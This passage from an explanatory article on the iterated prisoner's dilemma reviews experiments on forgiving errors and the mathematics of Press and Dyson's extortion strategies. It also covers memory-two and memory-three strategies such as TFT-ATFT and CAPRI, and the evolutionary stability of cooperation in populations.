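| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

Fudenberg and colleagues give two different figures for one entry in the first row, but both are less than half the rate in the second row. Participants in the first row's condition had little reason to be patient, because always-defect is the only equilibrium there. In the other conditions, most participants let a first defection pass when it might have been an error, and many said afterward that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. When there were no errors, participants let a first defection pass in only 42 percent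 of cases.

The lower error rate did not measurably reduce cooperation. The cooperation rate was 82 percent, compared with 78 percent without errors, and the difference is not statistically significant. At an error rate of 1/8, cooperation fell to 59 percent.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which mixture of 20 candidate strategies best explained participants' moves. In the three noisy conditions where cooperation could be an equilibrium and the error rate was 1/8, tit-for-tat accounted for only 6 to 9 percent of participants. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before retaliating. Tit-for-two-tats accounted for 20 percent when the benefit was four times the cost, and a version of grim trigger that tolerates two bad rounds in a row before defecting for good accounted for 28 percent when the benefit was twice the cost. In experiments without noise,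 tit-for-tat was usually the most common cooperative strategy.

People also seem to forgive by counting defections rather than at random. Generous tit-for-tat was not among the 20 candidates, but when Fudenberg and colleagues extended the method to include random strategies, most of the leniency still appeared to come from longer memories. They found no evidence that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift at the 1/8 error rate, even in the condition where it is an equilibrium. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had reported signs of it in a 1996 experiment, because their participants rarely cooperated after exploiting a partner. Fudenberg and colleagues object that win-stay, lose-shift also requires cooperating after mutual defection, which those participants rarely did, so an unforgiving strategy fits their behavior better. Contrite tit-for-tat was not a candidate either, although participants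 in the Fudenberg study knew about their own errors and could have used it.

Leniency paid, but the margin over tit-for-tat was small. Using the estimated mixture of strategies, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated what each would earn on average in a match. These are some of the results, in units, for an error rate of 1/8:

| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 × cost | Benefit 2 × cost | Benefit 4 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
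| Always-defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 21.04 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 29.67 |
| Always-cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 28.13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 6.34 | 25.36 |

Tit-for-tat earns about 2 percent less than tit-for-two-tats in the last column, a much smaller gap than the long-run theory suggests. Matches lasted only about eight rounds, so feuds had little time to build up, and many partners were lenient enough to end them. When cooperation was worth little, tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much as always-defect.

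The lenient players were also open to exploitation. When the benefit was 2.5 or 4 times the cost, a player who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned more than with any strategy people used, though by less than 1 percent. Hardly anyone tried this. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that it goes against people's intuitions about cooperation and that the gain was too small to notice. Axelrod's second tournament attracted people who looked for ways to exploit leniency, so leniency that is safe among inexperienced players in a laboratory may not be safe elsewhere.

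Leniency did not seem to come from kindness. In a separate task at the end of the session, participants could give money to a stranger, and those who gave more were no more likely to leave a defection unpunished. About a quarter of participants always defected even when the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, and they earned far less than the others. Many of them had almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it would earn them more.

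FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* entry, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classes it as successful. Fudenberg and colleagues think the experiment also limits what can be inferred from models that consider only memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Two of their conditions had no cooperative equilibrium in such strategies, yet people cooperated in 49 and 61 percent of moves. Another experiment, by Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette, hid the partner's moves and gave both players only a noisy signal that did not reveal who had defected. Participants therefore could not use tit-for-tat or contrition, and they relied mostly on the latest signal to decide whether to keep cooperating.

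## Extortion and how to withstand it

Feuds that start with a mistake hurt players who both want to cooperate. An opponent can also use retaliation deliberately, cooperating just enough to make it worthwhile for the other player to give in, while keeping most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a memory-one strategy can do this. Like tit-for-tat, it is a zero-determinant strategy, but the linear relation it imposes on the two players' long-run scores is unequal.

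William Press, a computer scientist, came across this class by accident. He recounts in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, that his search program kept crashing because it relied on a player's strategy always affecting that player's own score. He took the problem to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent him the general result a day later.

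### How one player can tie the two scores together

Press and Dyson's proof expresses the scores as determinants, which are numbers calculated from square arrays of numbers. The player imposes the relation between the scores by choosing probabilities that make one of these determinants zero. A simpler argument for the same result starts from the fact that a player's switches from cooperation to defection alternate with switches back, so their numbers differ by at most one. In the long run, the average change in the player's cooperation from one round to the next is therefore zero.

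A memory-one strategy determines how large that change should be after each outcome. Call its four probabilities p₁ to p₄, in the usual order, and let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds with each outcome. After mutual cooperation the player cooperates again with probability p₁, an expected change of p₁ − 1. After mutual defection the expected change is p₄. Taking all four outcomes together,

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

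The opponent's moves affect how often each outcome occurs, but the equation always holds. If the player chooses the probabilities so that the four expected changes are proportional to some combination of the two players' payoffs, the same combination of their average scores must be zero.

The strategy (¾, ¼, ½, ¼) holds the opponent to an average of exactly 2 points a round. The four numbers are the player's probabilities of cooperating after both cooperated, after only the player did, after only the opponent did, and after neither did. Subtracting 1 from the first two, where the player has just cooperated, gives the expected changes in the player's cooperation: −¼, −¾, ½ and ¼. The opponent's payoffs for the same outcomes are 3, 5, 0 and 1, which differ from 2 by 1, 3, −2 and −1. Each change is minus one quarter of the corresponding difference. The changes average to zero over a long game,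 so the differences must too. Always-cooperate and always-defect both get 2 points a round against this strategy, although the player who uses it averages 3.67 against always-cooperate and 0.75 against always-defect.

Press and Dyson show that a player can set an opponent's average score to any value between P and R in this way, but cannot fix their own. In the Edge discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak wrote that they had known about strategies that fix the opponent's score but not about the much larger class that links the two players' scores.

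An opponent can't escape the relation by remembering more of the match or by changing strategy quickly. Press and Dyson prove both points, and the argument above holds however the opponent chooses its moves. A longer memory can still help a player in other ways, such as recovering from mistakes.

### The extortion relation

An extortioner uses this power to claim a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain. If s_X is the extortioner's average score and s_Y the opponent's, the relation is

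s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point the opponent gains. Press and Dyson's example of such a strategy is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), and the table shows where its probabilities come from.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain above P | Opponent's gain above P | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × opponent's | Probability of cooperating next |
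|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner divides the imbalance in the fourth column by 26 and changes its probability of cooperating by that amount. These changes average zero, so the imbalance does too. Any divisor of 13 or more would work, and larger divisors make the extortioner respond more gradually. In a match of limited length, the expected total imbalance is at most 26 points, or 0.13 points a round over 200 rounds.

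Setting χ to 1 gives imbalances of 0, −5, 5 and 0. With a divisor of 5, the strategy is (1, 0, 1, 0), which is tit-for-tat. Because χ = 1 corresponds to an equal share, tit-for-tat keeps the two long-run scores equal. Larger divisors give other strategies that also keep the scores equal, such as (1, ½, ½, 0).

Against the extortioner in the table, an opponent who always cooperates meets cooperation in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or 1.91 points a round, while the extortioner averages 41/11, or 3.73. Other opponents get less, and so does the extortioner. These are the long-run averages without mistakes:

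| Opponent | Opponent's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Random play | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always-defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tit-for-tat and the extortioner end up in mutual defection because each imposes a relation on the scores. Tit-for-tat makes the two players' gains above P equal, while the extortioner makes its own gain three times its opponent's. Both relations can hold only if both gains are zero. The extortioner eventually defects after mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat copies the defection. The retaliation continues until both players defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again. If they start out cooperating, this takes about nine rounds on average.

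Tit-for-tat thus prevents the unequal split but does not restore cooperation. It also scores 0.91 points a round less than giving in would. Akin (2012) notes in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that always-cooperate is the best reply to extortion and that it gives the extortioner more than R. An opponent that only maximizes its own score therefore ends up accepting the unequal terms.

Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with χ = 5 against an opponent that began as an unconditional defector and repeatedly adjusted its four probabilities in small steps that raised its own score. In every run, the extortioner eventually reached its maximum of 3.94 points a round, while the opponent got 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, and some learning algorithms behave differently.

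A higher extortion factor brings the extortioner more from an opponent who always cooperates, but it leaves that opponent with less reason to do so:

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner's average | Cooperator's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| Very large | 4.33 | 1.00 |

According to *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, the folk theorem, a long-established result in game theory, already implied that a sufficiently long prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria in which one player gets more than the other. Press and Dyson contributed a simple class of strategies that never get less than the opponent and often get more.

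### Holding out against an extortioner

An opponent who understands what the extortioner is doing may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. With χ = 3, the opponent loses 0.91 points a round by refusing to cooperate, and the extortioner loses 2.73. The opponent benefits only if the extortioner eventually lowers its demand, which won't happen if the extortioner has left a fixed strategy running.

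The same reasoning applies to an extortioner whose opponent won't change. Against a committed tit-for-tat player, an extortioner with any χ above 1 earns 1 point a round, while steady cooperation earns 3. Extorting generous tit-for-tat earns 2.62 points, also less than 3. Among the opponents in the table above, only always-cooperate gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would. The player who adapts less therefore has the advantage. *Outlearning extortioners* makes a related argument that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

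Extortion is also hard to recognize. No single move reveals it, because the extortioner both cooperates and retaliates, and only the proportions are unfair. The definition is precise, as Knight and colleagues point out, but it applies to the probabilities, which an opponent can only estimate from past moves. With the payoffs used here, every zero-determinant strategy satisfies 3p₁ − 2p₂ − 2p₃ + p₄ = 1, a condition Wang and Lin (2017) derive in *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. To check it, an opponent needs enough rounds of each kind to estimate all four probabilities, and an extortioner who changes strategy in the meantime can spoil the estimate.

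### Stewart and Plotkin's tournament

Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, commented on Press and Dyson's result and reran Axelrod's tournament with several zero-determinant strategies added. One was an extortion strategy with χ = 2, called Extort-2. Another, ZDGTFT-2, was a generous relative that imposes

s_X − R = 2(s_Y − R).

Whenever the opponent averages less than 3 points, a player using ZDGTFT-2 averages twice as far below 3. The opponent's best reply is still to cooperate fully, but the generous player now bears most of the loss when cooperation is incomplete. One strategy with this effect, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), closely resembles generous tit-for-tat.

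In Wang and Lin's account, ZDGTFT-2 had the highest average score, above both tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat. Extort-2 came second to last, just ahead of always-defect. Ranking the strategies by matches won almost reversed the order. Always-defect won the most matches and Extort-2 the second most, while ZDGTFT-2 and both versions of tit-for-tat won none.

A field of just four of these strategies reproduces the ranking by score. When both players use zero-determinant strategies, both relations must hold, and this usually determines both scores. These are the long-run averages without mistakes, and each row shows what one strategy earns:

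| | Against Extort-2 | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against ZDGTFT-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1.67 | 0.78 | 3 | 3 | 2.11 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Extort-2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.89 | 1.22 |

ZDGTFT-2 loses to Extort-2 by 1.67 to 2.33 points a round, but tit-for-tat earns only 1 by resisting. Against always-defect, ZDGTFT-2 earns less than tit-for-tat, so it would lose its lead in a field with enough unconditional defectors. The scores of two tit-for-tat players can't be found from where their relations cross, because both players impose the same relation. It makes their scores equal but doesn't determine how high they are.

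Extort-2 did badly partly because none of its opponents adapted to it, and an extortioner profits most from opponents who learn to give in. Prentner adds that a zero-determinant player can control the scores only in its own matches. The other entries earned much of their total by cooperating with one another. As extortioners spread through a population, they face a similar problem because they meet one another more often, and two extortioners earn only 1 point each.

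### People against extortion programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds for money against one of four computer programs. The students did not know how long the match would last or what kind of opponent they had.

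| Program | Relation it imposed | Participants | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | Gain above P: 3 × the participant's | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | Gain above P: 1.5 × the participant's | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | Shortfall below R: 1.5 × the participant's | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | Shortfall below R: 3 × the participant's | 16 | €0.237 |

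The extortion programs outscored their human opponents on average, as the theory predicts, and the generous programs scored less than theirs. But the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortion programs. Participants also earned more against the generous programs, making about €0.28 a round against strong generosity and €0.13 against strong extortion, excluding a €10 attendance fee.

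Participants would have earned the most against all four programs by cooperating in every round, but they cooperated in only 34 percent of rounds against the extortion programs and 68 percent against the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. It rose only from 30 to 40 percent with the extortion programs, and that increase was not statistically significant. A third of the participants who faced extortion programs never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one in 30 of those who faced generous programs.

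Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment. Against strong extortion, participants who cooperated 10 percent less often earned about €0.011 less a round and cost the program €0.029. More than half of all participants said afterward that a wish for equality had influenced their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that participants had too little time to learn, since the programs were equally complicated and offered similar financial incentives to cooperate.

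Ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the difference, even if nobody recognized the extortion. Participants cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent of the time after it had defected. In a long match, a player who followed only these two rates would cooperate in about 37 percent of rounds against the extortion programs and 63 percent against the generous ones. The extortion programs also opened with a defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, so people who reciprocated could easily get stuck in mutual defection.

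Other experiments have found conditions in which extortion is profitable. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reported that extortion can earn more than generosity. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants held a stronger position than their partners. When partners could be replaced, the 13 stronger players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, while the 16 who did not averaged 22.1. The extortioners' partners averaged 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other partners. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes another such condition in its title. Refusing to cooperate seems to work best when the extortioner has no outside advantage and no reward for finishing ahead.

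### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, divide most well-known strategies for long games into partners and rivals. A partner strategy averages R against a copy of itself, and if an opponent's defections push its score below R, the opponent also gets less than R. A rival strategy never averages less than its opponent, and a friendly rival is a strategy that is both a partner and a rival. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner when g is below one third, while always-defect and all extortion strategies are rivals.

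Wang and Lin worked out which memory-one strategies are rivals while looking for a way to retaliate against extortioners. They found instead that no opponent can outscore an extortioner in the long run. Apart from a few borderline cases, a memory-one strategy is a rival exactly when p₄ = 0 and p₂ + p₃ ≤ 1. If p₄ were positive, always-defect would outscore it by defecting whenever it tried to restore cooperation. The balance equation shows why the two conditions are enough:

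(1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ − (1 − p₁)v₁ ≤ p₃v₃ ≤ (1 − p₂)v₃.

If p₂ is below 1, v₂ can't exceed v₃, so the player cooperates alone no more often than it defects alone. Generous tit-for-tat fails the test because its p₄ is g. Tit-for-tat just passes, since its p₂ is 0 and its p₃ is 1.

Without mistakes, tit-for-tat and grim trigger are friendly rivals. Once mistakes happen, a player has to forgive accidental defections to be a partner and punish deliberate ones to be a rival, without being able to tell them apart. No memory-one strategy can do both. Suppose two copies of a rival are cooperating, and one defects by mistake. In the next round, both cooperate with probability p₂p₃ and both defect with probability (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). Mutual defection is at least as likely as mutual cooperation because p₂ + p₃ is at most 1. It also lasts at least as long, since p₄ = 0 means only another mistake can end it.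 The players therefore spend at least as much time in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation.

A friendly rival needs to remember at least two rounds. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, searched for strategies that meet three requirements:

- **Efficiency:** two players who both use the strategy average close to R when mistakes are rare.
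- **Defensibility:** no opponent can lead the player into a repeating cycle of moves in which the opponent earns more.
- **Distinguishability:** the player earns more than an opponent who always cooperates, at least when mistakes sometimes happen.

Tit-for-two-tats is efficient but not defensible. Yi and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift can trap it in a four-round cycle in which tit-for-two-tats earns 6 points and its opponent earns 11. Distinguishability matters mainly in populations, where unconditional cooperators can otherwise multiply undetected and allow defectors to spread. It also reduces tit-for-tat's shortfall against unconditional cooperators.

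Efficiency and defensibility together also make a strategy unexploitable in a long game. The two players' average payoffs can't add up to more than 2R, and the opponent can't average more than the player using the strategy. The opponent therefore can't average more than R, which it could have had by cooperating.

### Tit-for-tat combined with its opposite

A strategy that remembers each player's last two moves must respond to 16 possible histories, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, deterministic strategies. Murase and Baek report that 7,639 of these are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. Yi and colleagues found that just four meet all three requirements. These four differ only in how they respond when both players make a mistake at the same time, and only one recovers.

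That strategy, TFT-ATFT, normally plays tit-for-tat. After defecting by mistake, it switches to anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the opponent's last move. It returns to tit-for-tat once both players are cooperating again, or if the opponent defects alone twice in a row. The top pair in this table shows how it repairs a mistake in round 3, and the bottom pair shows CAPRI, a strategy with a three-round memory:

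| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT-ATFT | C | C | D* | D | C | C |
| TFT-ATFT | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| | | | | | | |
| CAPRI | C | C | D* | C | C | C |
| CAPRI | C | C | C | D | C | C |

The TFT-ATFT player that made the mistake defects again in round 4, because the other player cooperated in round 3. In round 5 it cooperates while the other player defects, which makes up for the original mistake. Each player gets 6 points over rounds 3 to 5, three fewer than with steady cooperation.

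The player's own mistake has to trigger this repair, or an opponent could start it at will and exploit it. An opponent who defects meets ordinary tit-for-tat instead. If the opponent doesn't retaliate after the player's mistake, anti-tit-for-tat keeps defecting, which is how TFT-ATFT identifies unconditional cooperators.

### CAPRI

Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to examine deterministic strategies with a three-round memory, of which there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. About 7 trillion are friendly rivals, and 4.3 trillion of those also earn more than unconditional cooperators. That is still only about one strategy in four million. Murase and Baek singled out CAPRI because it follows five fairly simple rules, whose initials give it its name:

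- Cooperate if both players have been cooperating.
- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, and keep cooperating.
- Punish an opponent's defection once, then cooperate again if the opponent accepts it.
- Recover cooperation if either player cooperates after a period of mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

CAPRI repairs a mistake in two rounds, the fewest possible for a defensible strategy, which has to retaliate at least once. Each player loses only one point, as with two contrite tit-for-tat players. The repair wouldn't be safe with a two-round memory. If a player defected alone two rounds ago and the opponent defected alone in the last round, the opponent may be punishing a mistake or may have defected again after being punished. The round before those two settles the question:

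| | Player's last three moves | Opponent's last three moves | CAPRI's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player made a mistake, and the opponent punished it | C, D, C | C, C, D | Cooperate |
| The opponent defected, was punished and defected again | C, D, C | D, C, D | Defect |

A player who couldn't tell these histories apart would forgive in both cases, and an opponent could repeat the second one for profit.

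These are the long-run averages when mistakes are very rare:

| Strategy | Against a copy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| TFT-ATFT | 3 | 3.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| CAPRI | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

CAPRI starts exploiting an unconditional cooperator after its own first mistake goes unpunished, and a single later mistake doesn't stop it. In a 200-round match with a 1 percent error rate, the exploitation typically starts about halfway through, so CAPRI gains much less than the table suggests. Against tit-for-tat, CAPRI earns less than another tit-for-tat player would. When the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, CAPRI punishes it. The tit-for-tat player then retaliates, as it would against a contrite player, and CAPRI stops cooperating.

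Murase and Baek describe CAPRI as closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat. In a test against randomly chosen strategies with a three-round memory, CAPRI usually outscored its opponent, whereas TFT-ATFT mostly tied. Neither can earn more than 1 point a round against an extortioner. An extortioner keeps any gain it makes above P larger than its opponent's, and a rival strategy never gains less than its opponent, so both gains fall to zero. Friendly rivals cooperate reliably with one another, but they can't make an extortioner with a fixed strategy cooperate.

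### What these strategies need to observe

A player using TFT-ATFT must know what both players did in the last two rounds, and a CAPRI player needs the last three. Neither has to judge the opponent's intentions or keep a record of who is at fault. Neither strategy uses random choices, which Murase and Baek consider an advantage for rules that people or governments might follow. A zero-determinant player must know the payoffs to calculate its probabilities, but CAPRI's rules stay the same whatever the exact payoffs are. Players can also safely announce either strategy in advance, since knowing it doesn't help an opponent outscore them.

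Both strategies depend on the players seeing each other's moves correctly. If one player misreads cooperation as defection, two TFT-ATFT players start taking turns defecting, and two CAPRI players end up in mutual defection. They stay there until someone makes a mistake in carrying out a move. Yi and colleagues therefore expect TFT-ATFT to cope with misreadings only if they are much rarer than mistaken moves.

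The proofs also assume very long matches in which later rounds count as much as earlier ones, and Yi and colleagues warn that this could seriously limit their strategy's practical use. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports that another strategy with a two-round memory, memory-two bilateral reciprocity, outperforms many opponents while earning high scores. Murase and Baek think that people could play CAPRI because its rules are simple, but they leave testing this to future experiments.

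## Populations in which strategies spread or die out

In the tournaments described so far, the set of strategies was fixed in advance. In a population, the mix of opponents changes over time, because people copy strategies that earn well and animals that do well leave more offspring. A strategy can therefore destroy its own success by driving out the opponents it does well against. A strategy that never wins a match can also still take over the population.

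### Axelrod's ecological simulation

Axelrod used the scores from his second tournament to simulate a thousand generations of such a population. All the programs began with equal shares. In each generation, a program's share changed in proportion to its average score against the current mixture, so if it scored 10 percent above the population average, its share grew by 10 percent.

By the fifth generation, the 11 lowest-ranking programs had shrunk to half their original share of the population. By the fiftieth, the bottom third of the programs had almost disappeared, and most of the middle third was shrinking. Tit-for-tat led from the start, and after a thousand generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

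Harrington's program also grew for about 200 generations. It got much of its score by exploiting weak programs. As these died out, it fell behind the successful nice programs, and by the thousandth generation it had died out too.

Three strategies are enough to produce the same rise and fall. The table applies Axelrod's rule to 200-round matches, starting with equal shares.

| Generation | Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | Always-defect |
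|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| 5 | 48% | 21% | 30% |
| 10 | 71% | 20% | 8% |
| 15 | 78% | 21% | 1% |

Always-defect has the highest average at first, with 468 points, compared with 466 for tit-for-tat and 400 for always-cooperate. It gets most of those points from always-cooperate, which becomes rarer as a result, and always-defect's share of the population falls after the second generation.

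The simulation only redistributes shares among the strategies present at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that new arrivals might well hurt tit-for-tat, because naive cooperators are safe in a population full of reciprocators, and their presence attracts defectors. The last row of the table shows such cooperators surviving. A fifth of the population still cooperates unconditionally, and nothing reduces that share once the defectors have gone.

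### How reciprocity starts among defectors

Tit-for-tat started with a third of the population in the example above. Spreading from almost nothing is harder. Axelrod considers a population of unconditional defectors with w = 0.9, where each expects 10 points from a match. A lone tit-for-tat player expects only 9, because it loses the first round to each defector.

The result changes if several tit-for-tat players arrive together and sometimes meet one another, since each of those matches is worth 30 points. If p is the share of their matches that they play among themselves, they outscore the defectors when

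30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21.

Tit-for-tat players can invade a population of defectors if just under 5 percent of their meetings are with each other. Unconditional cooperators, who earn nothing from defectors, would need a third of their meetings to be with each other. Axelrod proves that no strategy can invade with a smaller share of such meetings than tit-for-tat needs.

For other values of w, the threshold is (1 − w)/(3 − w) with these payoffs. It is one fifth when w is one half, though tit-for-tat could not hold its ground there, because w is below the two thirds it needs. At the continuation probability of the second tournament, it is one meeting in 579. (Axelrod gives one in a thousand, which is slightly too few.)

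This calculation assumes that the newcomers are so rare that defectors hardly ever meet them, but that they still meet one another, as neighbors or relatives might. If everyone meets at random, defectors also profit from tit-for-tat, earning 14 points in each match with a tit-for-tat player. Tit-for-tat then has to make up more than 1/17 of the whole population, so a handful of tit-for-tat players scattered through a large population would fail.

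Defectors can't return by arriving in a cluster. They earn 14 points from each tit-for-tat player and 10 from each other, while the natives earn 30 from each other. Axelrod extends this result to every nice strategy that can resist a single newcomer. Invaders can't average more than 3 points a round with one another, and if they earned more than that from the natives, one of them could have invaded alone. In his account, cooperation can therefore start in small groups and then resist invasion.

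### How kindness lets defectors return

Axelrod's result rules out newcomers who outscore the natives, but not newcomers who do equally well. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everyone else, so their numbers rise or fall by chance.

Suppose one player in a population of 100 switches from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate. Neither strategy has an advantage, so the expected number of unconditional cooperators stays at one. If players change strategy one at a time, the number has a 1 in 50 chance of reaching 50 before it falls to zero. In a population of 1,000, the chance of reaching half the population is 1 in 500. Such drift is slow, but it can start again whenever another player switches to always-cooperate.

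In 200-round matches, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators all earn 600 points. If y is the share of unconditional cooperators, a rare defector averages 204(1 − y) + 1,000y, which exceeds 600 when y is above 396/796, or about half. If each round is instead followed by another with probability w, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2w), which is 44 percent when w is 0.9 and stays below half however long the players expect to go on.

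Mistakes speed up the spread of unconditional cooperators among tit-for-tat players. Unconditional cooperators don't retaliate after a mistaken defection, so they avoid the feuds that greatly reduce tit-for-tat players' scores. They therefore score higher and spread without relying on chance.

The testing strategy described earlier exploits cooperators more selectively than always-defect. It defects once and keeps defecting only if the opponent doesn't retaliate, so it earns 998 points against an unconditional cooperator and still earns 599 against tit-for-tat. A single tester outscores the natives if more than one player in 399 cooperates unconditionally. But two testers do badly against each other. Both defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2, and since neither has retaliated, both defect from then on and earn only 202 points each. The testers' share of the population therefore stops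 growing once it roughly equals the share of unconditional cooperators.

### Would exploiting unconditional cooperators protect cooperation?

The testers in this example help the tit-for-tat players by driving down the number of unconditional cooperators long before it reaches the level that always-defect needs. This suggests that a cooperative population would be safer if its members exploited anyone who never retaliates, which is why Yi and colleagues required their strategies to do so.

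Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population of players who at first chose their moves at random. Every 100 generations, they added a few players with a randomly chosen memory-one strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 90 percent of the runs had reached steady cooperation after ten million generations. Strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated nearly 92 percent of these cooperative populations, and tit-for-tat and its generous version accounted for the rest. The encyclopedia's explanation is that tit-for-tat allows softer strategies to spread, which lets defectors in, while win-stay, lose-shift keeps them out.

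But this protection is temporary. A player who tests a tit-for-tat player loses one point, so once unconditional cooperators fall below one in 399, players who never test earn more than those who do. Although everyone benefits from the testing, only the testers bear the loss, so selection removes them and drift can begin again.

When win-stay, lose-shift defects by mistake, it discovers whether its opponent retaliates, so it doesn't lose points on deliberate tests. It does lose points to unconditional defectors, because it cooperates with them every other round. According to the encyclopedia, defectors can displace it if they invade in numbers above 10 percent of the population.

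Exploiting unconditional cooperators also guards against only one kind of harmless newcomer. Another kind might treat natives and soft opponents exactly as the natives do, but fail to punish a defection in round 50. If no native ever defects in round 50, this difference will not show until a newcomer defects in that round.

### Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population using it would eliminate any small group of newcomers with a different strategy. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, V(i, j) is what strategy i earns against j. The native strategy i must satisfy one of two conditions for every other strategy j:

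- V(i, i) > V(j, i), so newcomers do worse against natives than natives do
- V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) > V(j, j), so newcomers do equally well against natives but worse against each other

Axelrod required only that V(i, i) be at least as large as V(j, i), a condition he called collective stability. Tit-for-tat meets this condition when w is at least two thirds. It does not meet Maynard Smith's condition, because tit-for-tat and always-cooperate get the same score whether they play each other or themselves.

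Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that this failure applies to every pure strategy, meaning every strategy that makes no random choices, and that this casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about reciprocity. Any such strategy has imitators that behave identically when everyone uses the original strategy and differ only after some sequence of moves that never occurs in those matches. A rare third strategy that produces this sequence can give an imitator an advantage over the original.

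Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats each earn 600 points in 200 rounds against themselves or each other, so they look the same until someone defects. If a few players use suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in round 1 and then copies its opponent's previous move, the two strategies score differently. Tit-for-tat alternates defections with these players and earns 500 points. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against the first defection and earns 597, so it has the advantage and spreads.

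Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak replied that the two sides were using different definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their weaker definition requires only that a sufficiently small group of invaders, who may use several different strategies, fail to drive the natives to extinction. Many strategies meet this requirement when w is high enough, including some that cooperate in every round and some that never cooperate.

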